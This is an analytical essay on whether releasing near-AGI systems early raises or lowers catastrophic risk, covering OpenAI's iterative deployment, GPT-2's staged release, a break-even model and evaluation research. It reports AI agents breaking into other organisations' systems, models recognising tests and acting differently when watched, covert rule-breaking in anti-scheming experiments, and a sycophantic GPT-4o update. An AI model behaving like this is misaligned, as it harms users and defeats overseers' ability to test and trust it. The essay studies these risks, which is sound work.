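# Does Releasing Near-AGI Systems Early Reduce or Increase Long-Run Catastrophic Risk?

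## What counts as deploying a near-AGI system early?

Iterative deployment means releasing each stronger AI system in turn and using what people learn from it to prepare the next. Its defenders argue that developers and societies need to encounter AI failures while they are still survivable, before far more capable systems arrive. Critics argue that early release speeds up competition, that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and that the policy uses up time people will need to correct problems.

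The best-known defender of iterative deployment is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the approach the only known way to make the technology safe at the DealBook Summit in November 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, recalled that his team had considered the alternative when it launched its first API (the interface through which outside software calls a model). He found switching on a finished system with no prior exposure to the outside world the most frightening option. At the time of these remarks, California's attorney general was suing OpenAI over an incident in which its AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether that incident is evidence about release depends on how release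 is defined.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Other definitions differ. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans". The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* relayed a report that the company's contract with Microsoft requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable tasks and also generate at least $100 billion in profit. A model could meet one of these tests years before it met the other. A near-AGI system can do long and varied tasks with little help, but people can still correct it. Their ability to correct it matters for the whole dispute, because a policy of learning from failure works only if people can still act on what they learn.

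Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including permanent loss of human control. OpenAI's March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* describes harms ranging from damage to one person, through "painful setbacks for humanity", to an irrecoverable loss of human thriving. Only the far end of that range is catastrophic in this sense.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system acts against those intentions, for instance by taking harmful steps that nobody asked for or by undermining human control. In misuse, the system does what a person wants, but the person wants something harmful. OpenAI's examples include scams, phishing and surveillance. Withholding a model blocks most misuse because criminals need access to it, but a misaligned model can still do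 damage through the systems it is connected to, which may include those of the company that built it. OpenAI also listed a third kind of harm, societal disruption, such as rising inequality or social tension. Wide use can cause it even when every user means well and every model works as intended.

### Building, using and releasing

A developer planning a strong model must decide how fast to build it, when to let its own staff use it, and when to let anyone else use it. The word "deploy" doesn't clearly separate these decisions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that in most cases the term could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include a company's internal use.

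*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This can be more dangerous than external deployment. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, in their own research. Unlike an outside chatbot, an internal research system may be able to execute code on company servers and alter production systems. It may also direct other AI systems with little human oversight. Outside customers get metered and logged access with narrow permissions.

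OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 shows that a company can make separate decisions about building, internal use and release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the Hugging Face incident the company limited building by pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, and from then on it restricted internal use by requiring monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools. It released Astra generally on 3 September, but at first reserved the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had restarted the large training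 run, and with it work on future versions, on 28 August, six days before the general release.

The Hugging Face incident involved no decision to release. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but so did an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reported that the unreleased model played a key role. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own products here, but if it is right, the public version was the safer one. Holding a model back lowers the risk of misuse and may calm rivals, but it does little about a misaligned model that already has tools and a network inside the company.

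"Early" also needs a reference point. It can mean within weeks of the end of training, or before the developer knows how the system is likely to fail. The arguments for and against iterative deployment both concern this lack of knowledge, which a long wait does not necessarily fix.

### Degrees of release

Release is also a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, using generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022. The levels differ in how much of a system outsiders can study and alter, and in whether the developer can reverse the release decision.

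| Level | What outsiders can do | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only staff use the system | Yes, unless the model leaks |
| Gradual or staged | Use successive versions, or gain access in successive groups | Depends on the form each stage takes |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's website or app | Yes, by cutting off access |
| API | Connect their own software, under limits and tracking | Yes, by cutting off access |
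| Downloadable | Run and modify the model on their own machines | No |
| Fully open | The same, with training data and code as well | No |

Restricted release, which limits a model to chosen users or blocks some of its abilities, can apply at several of these levels. General release covers any form open to the public or to any paying customer. Open weights means publishing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Release becomes irreversible at this level. Once people hold the weights, the developer can't track what they do or stop them from removing the safety controls, as Solaiman noted. Restricting downloads to approved researchers is a weak barrier, since recipients can pass the files on. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after it opened hosted access.

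A company can revoke access to a model by shutting off its API, but it cannot recall phishing emails the model has already written or erase what competitors have learned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that rivals can distil or reverse-engineer a model they have access to, and that the perception of progress alone changes what other developers do. For this reason, he distinguished open from closed iterative deployment, arguing that a developer who keeps control of the model can responsibly move much faster.

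### What "while the stakes are low" assumes

In its February 2023 statement, OpenAI said it wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low" and hoped to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". This reasoning assumes that a failure now is survivable and that a later one may not be. It needs both assumptions, because early release would be the wrong way to learn if failures were already fatal, and there would be no need to rush if they were always survivable. It also assumes that someone can tell when failures stop being survivable. OpenAI allowed for that moment, writing that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In Mowshowitz's view, the policy works only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

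The stakes may no longer be low in late 2026. In September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach it. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction. In August, OpenAI announced, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reported, that Astra had solved ten long-running mathematics problems at a cost of about $2,000 each. Astra's hacking ability increases the harm that a failure could do, and its mathematical results are a sign that such systems are no longer narrow tools.

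So "low" no longer fits, though "survivable" has so far. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, and people contained it. But we would see the same run of survivable failures whether or not the next one is survivable, so we can infer little from it about the next, more capable system.

OpenAI's justification has also changed. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Altman argued the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them. This trade-off can hold when stakes are high. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that by 30 November the company was proposing that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, with the first test centred on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal governs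 how fast developers build but leaves open how much they must know before releasing a system.

### GPT-2 and the argument over caution

The dispute over how much caution is enough goes back to GPT-2, a language model that was nowhere near AGI. OpenAI had trained it simply to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a coherent page of prose, though it sometimes described fires burning under water.

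OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version of the model and a technical paper. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it was withholding the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, called its decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

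Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academics in language processing as largely negative, with critics claiming that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention.

OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. It developed this plan along the way, adopting the term "staged release" only in May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, it revised its stance on withholding the model.

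Between stages, OpenAI and its partners looked for reasons to stop. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more inclined to publish the largest model. But a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to generate propaganda for four ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company judged too low for the tool to be used alone. OpenAI also monitored online forums and found discussion of misuse but no code or working attacks. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*,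 warned that such monitoring would probably miss states and sophisticated criminals.

The delay was a limited barrier. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still completed its staged release to give the field a full test case. Visible misuse stayed rare, but nobody can say how much the delay contributed, because there is no comparison case in which OpenAI released the full model in February.

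In a March 2025 post, OpenAI described its withholding of GPT-2 six years earlier as an example of an approach it had since moved away from. It wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden leap, in which case the only way to practice would be to treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expected continuous progress, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

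Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the GPT-2 release and objected at once. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said no part of the decision rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

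The documents of 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI cited fake news and spam as its reasons then and did not mention a leap to AGI. Solaiman and colleagues described using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is in effect iterative deployment. OpenAI's later account has some support too. The company presented the decision partly as a rehearsal, a case study for the developers of more powerful models, so some of the caution was for the future rather than for GPT-2. But rehearsing makes sense whether progress is sudden or gradual. Mowshowitz defended the staging on similar grounds, as a way to test whether the model was harmless while OpenAI could still turn it off. That overstates the control OpenAI had, because it could not recall a model size it had already published for download and could only hold back the next one.

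Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He read the 2025 passage as treating concerns as alarmist unless someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and he called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". In the same post, OpenAI also wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, which is hard to reconcile with the attitude he described. Where the burden lies affects how people judge a case like GPT-2's, where months of looking turned up little harm. Someone who thinks the developer must show safety will see those months as the time needed to find out, while someone who thinks the critic must show danger will see them as lost.

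## Why might releasing weaker systems first lower the final risk?

People make most technologies safe by using them, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. This works only if people can still make the fix after a failure. If the first AI system released were also the first one strong enough to escape human control, its developers would have one chance to get it right, and their confidence in it would rest on theory and laboratory tests. OpenAI's February 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, presented iterative deployment as the way to avoid this.

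OpenAI expected these releases to give its staff experience of running the systems and let users find out for themselves what the systems did well and badly. It also expected them to give policymakers time to write regulation and the economy time to adjust before AI sped up everything else. It did not try to work all this out in advance because, it said, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

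According to the same statement, OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This supports building strong models more than releasing them, because a company can study its strongest model without selling access to it. The case for release has to rest on what only outsiders can supply, such as unexpected uses, determined misuse and the slow adjustment of institutions.

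In March 2025 OpenAI tied its policy of releasing weaker systems first to its newer expectation that progress would be continuous, with no sudden leap to AGI. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the one before, its failures should resemble the previous system's failures on a slightly larger scale, and a fix that worked last time has a fair chance of working again. OpenAI concluded that if progress is continuous, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It added that people in the field who expected a leap saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

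If a company holds back three generations of models and then releases the fourth, the public experiences a sudden jump even if the company's own progress was smooth. Early release prevents that jump, but it can't smooth out a jump in the technology itself, which might happen if AI systems took over AI research. In 2023, OpenAI thought that AGI might speed up its own progress, and that the final stages would probably go quickly even after a slow start. If so, people would have the least time to learn from each system during those final stages, when the lessons would matter most.

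*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) restated OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. Altman wrote that society has to contend with, understand and integrate each level of AI capability, and that this takes time. He added that the policy was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company still had to do good technical work on alignment. He called the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. His view of GPT-2 is closer to Miles Brundage's account than to OpenAI's post of March 2025.

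### When OpenAI said it would change course

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the harms of release could outweigh the benefits if it empowered malicious actors, disrupted society and the economy, or accelerated an unsafe race. It also expected that leading developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. It did not specify how to measure the balance of harms and benefits.

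The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared this to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. He doubted there would be a single, obvious moment when the threat became real, and worried that a company with products to sell would keep waiting for final proof. He had similar questions about OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival comes close to AGI first. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and Alexander asked who would judge the odds.

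By 2025 OpenAI had a more practical plan for what to do if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits. The company would probably test the model in secure settings, and it might limit access to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These measures would restrict release but not slow development.

In 2026 Altman set a limit on the risks he wanted the world to accept. In a Politico interview quoted in The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, he ruled out "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI. In a Fortune interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he called even a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade unacceptable. Such a limit works only if somebody can estimate the risk, and in the same interview Altman said that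 no lab had solved alignment.

Altman defended iterative deployment under pressure at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. Infobae reports that he called the Hugging Face break-in a complete error. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), which relays the New York Times, he also described such incidents as lessons. However, the Hugging Face lesson came from a test rather than a release.

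Altman made two concessions at the same event. IT之家's *奥尔特曼称 OpenAI 没法让所有人满意，必须平衡 AI 安全与发展* reports that he acknowledged safety, alignment and monitoring become markedly harder as models grow more capable. That makes a fix for one system less likely to work on the next. In TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, he calls a "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing and calls for more caution. In 2023, OpenAI gave an unsafe race as one reason for reconsidering continuous deployment.

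Twelve days later, Altman and Brockman came closer to a condition that others could check when they proposed capability thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

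### Five premises

OpenAI has not set its argument out as a list, but the argument needs at least these five claims to be true:

1. Early failures are survivable. People can contain the damage and still correct the system afterwards.
2. Early failures teach things that remain true of later, stronger systems.
3. Someone acts on those lessons before the dangerous systems arrive.
4. Release does not cost too much time by bringing the dangerous systems forward.
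5. Developers cannot get the same lessons more cheaply, for example by testing in private or releasing to a few users.

Early release would plainly be wrong if failures were already fatal, but the argument for it can also fail in less obvious ways. If nobody acts on the lessons, the final risk stays the same and people have less time to deal with it. If private testing would have taught the same lessons, release may do little harm, but safety is no longer a reason for it.

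OpenAI has itself qualified some of these claims. In 2025 it warned against assuming that current training methods produce aligned systems by default, and described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged Altman on how far such lessons apply to later systems. OpenAI's plans for secure testing and trusted users also imply that a company can learn a lot without general release.

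It is hard for early failures to be both survivable and instructive, because a system too weak to do serious harm also differs in important ways from the systems people worry about. Alexander gives the example of 1970s industrial robot arms, which would have taught alignment researchers nothing useful about controlling an AGI. A system that closely resembles a dangerous one would teach much more, but its failures might be dangerous too. The best systems to learn from are therefore those just below the point where failures stop being survivable, but developers don't know where that point is. This makes the argument for early release hardest to apply to near-AGI systems, where it matters most.

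### A break-even rule

Release speeds up learning about safety but may shorten the time available for it. If early failures are survivable, the argument depends on this trade-off, which a simple rule can make explicit. The rule is an illustration, not an estimate, and its figures are invented unless the text says otherwise.

Let T be the number of years until dangerous systems arrive if nobody releases early, and let s be the number of years by which early release shortens that time. Let g be the proportional increase in the rate of safety learning from early release, so g = 50% means people learn 1.5 times as much each year. Let k be the share of that increase that carries over to the dangerous systems.

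Count one year of safety learning at the ordinary rate as one unit. Without early release, people have T units when the dangerous systems arrive. With early release they have only T − s years, but each of those years yields 1 + kg units. Early release leaves them better prepared when

(T − s)(1 + kg) > T

Dividing both sides by T − s and subtracting 1 gives

kg > s/(T − s)

Suppose dangerous systems are ten years away and early release brings them two years closer. Then s/(T − s) is 2/8, so the useful gain in learning has to exceed 25%. If the systems are three years away and release brings them one year closer, the threshold is 1/2, or 50%. If only half of the gain carries over (k = 0.5), g has to exceed 100% in the three-year case, which means that release must more than double the rate at which people learn about safety.

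| Years without early release (T) | Years lost to release (s) | Useful gain needed (k × g) | Gain needed if half carries over (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 200% |
| 20 | 12 | 150% | 300% |

Losing a year matters more when fewer years remain. Making up for one lost year takes a gain of about 11% when T is ten and 50% when T is three. Not everyone considers the one-year row far-fetched. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in November 2026 that a swarm of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

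The last row uses figures from Alexander's essay. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) around 2043, which left alignment researchers twenty years. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which left eight. Using these figures as T and s gives a very high threshold, but s should include only the time lost because of release, so counting all twelve years would be a mistake. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. A forecast can also move because people discover that AI was already further along than they thought, in which case nobody lost any time. And some of the real acceleration came from OpenAI's research, which would have happened even without a public product.

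The rule leaves out the direct harm from release, through misuse and disruption. It also doesn't account for differences in how people respond to what they learn. Release is worth more than the rule suggests if governments act more readily on a public failure than on a laboratory finding, and worth less if they get used to small failures and stop paying attention. The rule counts every year equally, though researchers may learn more from a year studying a stronger model than from a year studying a weak one. It also compares early release only with no early release, but a restricted release might deliver most of the gain and lose less time.

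A more basic limitation is that the rule compares amounts of learning but gives no threshold for how much is enough. If making a dangerous system safe depends on one particular discovery, 20% more knowledge without that discovery may make no difference.

The rule also treats T as known. Suppose dangerous systems are equally likely to be three or ten years away, release brings them one year closer, and people learn 25% faster after release. In the ten-year case, people gain the equivalent of 11.25 years of ordinary learning instead of 10. In the three-year case, they gain 2.5 instead of 3. Release therefore increases learning on average but reduces it in the three-year case, when people would know the least.

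### Could postponing failure make it worse?

The break-even rule assumes that more safety learning leads to a better outcome. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question this for cases where failure is coming anyway. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so with it she might die instead of breaking a few bones. A safety measure that postpones an AI failure could likewise make the failure worse if the system grows more powerful in the meantime.

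Their full version allows for uncertainty about how bad any given failure would be, and has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
- If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

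The argument's conclusion is that we should not provide AI safety measures. Its proponents define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think the argument would work with some other definitions. The Hugging Face break-in does not meet this definition. They also exempt most ordinary safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

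Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion as a puzzle and sort the possible replies into three groups. Optimists say that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety takes very fine control, while causing damage does not. Similarly, hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Even if AI also helps with safety, the balance between protection and harm will still fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause failure.

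Those who favour mitigation want to limit the damage when an AI system fails, as a net softens a climber's fall. Cappelen and colleagues think that the same limits apply to mitigation, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. They accept ordinary mitigation, and concede that some measures complicate their argument. For example, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a good idea overall.

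The remaining group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, say that the first failure isn't all that matters. In one of their examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but is plainly right. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but doubt that AI is similar, because nobody can be sure that later AI disasters will happen whatever people do now.

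Holists also reply that people learn from failures. The climber may change her approach after a broken ankle but not after a minor tumble. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb, for the same reason. This is their weakest answer, because it assumes that one climb does not change the next, which these holists dispute. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a serious first failure would end all climbing for good, though they call this view somewhat naive.

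The argument by Cappelen and colleagues only partly supports iterative deployment. Releasing a system early, rather than perfecting it in private, makes failures happen while AI is weaker, and defenders of the policy agree that this is better than failing later with a stronger system. But after each failure, developers repair the system and build a stronger one. By Cappelen and colleagues' reasoning, each repair makes a later failure worse because it lets developers build more powerful systems before that failure happens. Iterative deployment avoids this objection if the lessons also affect how powerful a system developers are willing to build, which is close to Mowshowitz's point that the policy should help them find out when to stop.

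The argument depends mainly on whether failure is certain. Someone who thinks safety work has a reasonable chance of preventing catastrophe has good reason to do it, even if it would make any failure worse. The argument also depends on AI growing more powerful while the safety measure holds. A pause in development can postpone failure without making AI more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible policy consequences.

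### Waiting between releases

Alexander made a simpler objection on Astral Codex Ten. He accepted OpenAI's reasons for going gradually but pointed out that they support a much slower schedule than the company's. A developer who followed them would release one system, wait until society had fully adapted to it and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within a few months. Alexander thought nobody could believe that society had even partially adapted to any of these. OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not research in secret and release everything at once, and there are many better plans between that extreme and full speed.

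This objection to OpenAI's 2023 text is hard to answer. People need time to understand new systems, adapt the economy and write regulation. Those are all reasons for long intervals between releases, and OpenAI gave no reason in that text for short ones.

The best reply is that one company cannot make the whole industry wait. If OpenAI stopped, its rivals would go on building, and the next strong system would come from a developer that might be less careful. Alexander made this reply himself, in an argument about saving a lead for the most dangerous period. He also described a "fire alarm" argument, which holds that an AI system will at some point do something frightening enough to bring governments and researchers together, and that it would be better for this to happen five years before the dangerous systems arrive than five months before. Moving fast now might lengthen that interval.

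He was sceptical of all these arguments. They work only if giving up time now really gains time later, a little time later is worth a lot of time now, and companies and governments behave well at the end. He also had evidence that waiting would have been useful. Alignment researchers told him in 2023 that existing models kept them busy and that they would prefer to understand those before the next generation came out. One said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

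Alexander's schedule limits when companies release models but not when they build them. If a company keeps building while it waits, its private models get further ahead of anything the public has seen, and its next release is the sudden jump that gradual release was supposed to prevent. For the schedule to work, it has to delay building too. Waiting until society has "fully adapted" is also too strict a standard, since societies are still adapting to technologies that are decades old. A more practical rule would be to wait until people would learn little from waiting longer.

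The reply about rivals may justify OpenAI's speed, but it bases the pace of releases on competition instead of society's need for time. If competition does set the pace, the remedy is an agreement that lets all companies slow down together. OpenAI had moved in this direction by late 2026. In September, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported that Altman expected companies like his to have to slow releases so that their controls could catch up. InfoCom reports that OpenAI presents its proposed common standards as a way for companies to take precautions without falling behind.

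Developers who adopted the first of the proposed thresholds would have to show that they could monitor their models before going further. This resembles the half of Alexander's schedule that concerns researchers, but a monitoring test does not measure whether schools, courts or employers have adjusted. Those adjustments usually take years, much longer than the delays companies have announced. OpenAI partially paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its new advanced models by six weeks, and said that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

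## What do developers learn from release that testing does not show them?

The case for early release assumes that developers cannot learn the same things more easily in private. In a March 2025 post, OpenAI argued that laboratory experiments are not enough to make AGI safe, and that iterative deployment helps it understand threats from real use. Real use probably does reveal threats that testing misses, because it is far larger and more varied than any test, lasts longer, and includes hostile users. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

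### What tests leave out

The worst failures are likely to be rare, so a test may include too few conversations to reveal them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, this failure would happen about 50 times a week. Release would reveal the failure if somebody noticed it, but people would be harmed until then.

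Testers also can't write tests for faults or uses they haven't thought of. In 2025 OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Williams and colleagues point out that developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult or adversarial, so the results are little help in predicting how often a fault will occur in ordinary use.

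The evidence on long interactions is less clear. After a faulty update in 2025, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). But when Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of a conversation instead of one, their predictions did not improve meaningfully. Their count covered specific kinds of misbehaviour in single replies, however, so it would not capture a user's growing dependence on a chatbot over several weeks.

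Hostile users have motives and budgets that testers lack. Semafor's *Google spots AI-assisted zero-day cyberattack* reports that Google found attackers using AI to detect a previously unknown software flaw, the first such case it had seen. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) reports that, according to Google, commercially motivated users sent its Gemini chatbot more than 100,000 prompts in one session, apparently to train a cheaper copy. Google's testers could have tried this, but they could not have known that anyone would think it worth the expense.

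Ars Technica noted that Google's threat reports are self-assessments that present the company as both victim and hero. They cover only misuse that the company caught and chose to publish, so they are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by giving separate copies of the model records of its work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. For every type of traditional test, the copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests. They mislabelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and many of those came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The copies relied mostly on crude clues, such as exam-style questions.

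A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one while it works. Williams and colleagues therefore searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Broader reasoning about graders or oversight appeared in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

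Training can make models more likely to write that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published experiments on training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue aims of their own. In one training run, the rate at which the model wrote that it was in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, notes a large increase after training meant only to improve the model's abilities, so the anti-scheming training can't be the only cause. It also describes a newer study in which Bharadwaj and Kirk followed an open model, OLMo-3, through its training. The model almost never mentioned tests during pretraining. Fine-tuning on example answers increased such remarks substantially, training on people's preferences suppressed them, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers brought them back.

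Researchers disagree about how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. Knecht and colleagues added and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In the Apollo and OpenAI experiments, reasoning about being in a test reduced the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, so some of the apparent benefit of anti-scheming training may have come from models recognising the test.

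Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test may not be enough to detect the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training can make them score as safer, even if they never mention a test.

These doubts have already limited what outside testers can conclude. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on Apollo's preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about alignment without substantial further experiments. When Anthropic then suppressed a pattern inside the model associated with testing, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6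 Astra System Card* warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

Models do far less of this reasoning in real conversations, so real use is better evidence of how they normally behave. But it does not show what a model would do in a rare, dangerous situation that users have not yet created.

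### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns.

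VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was flattering users excessively, including by supporting delusions. OpenAI was also watching early usage, and by Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for flattery, promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good, and planned an optional trial phase for some releases.

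Release exposed the model's flattery, but OpenAI could have caught it earlier. The testers had noticed something, and a specific test for flattery might have confirmed it. Real use reveals a fault only if developers collect the right evidence about it. The small trial with real users gave a misleading result because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery.

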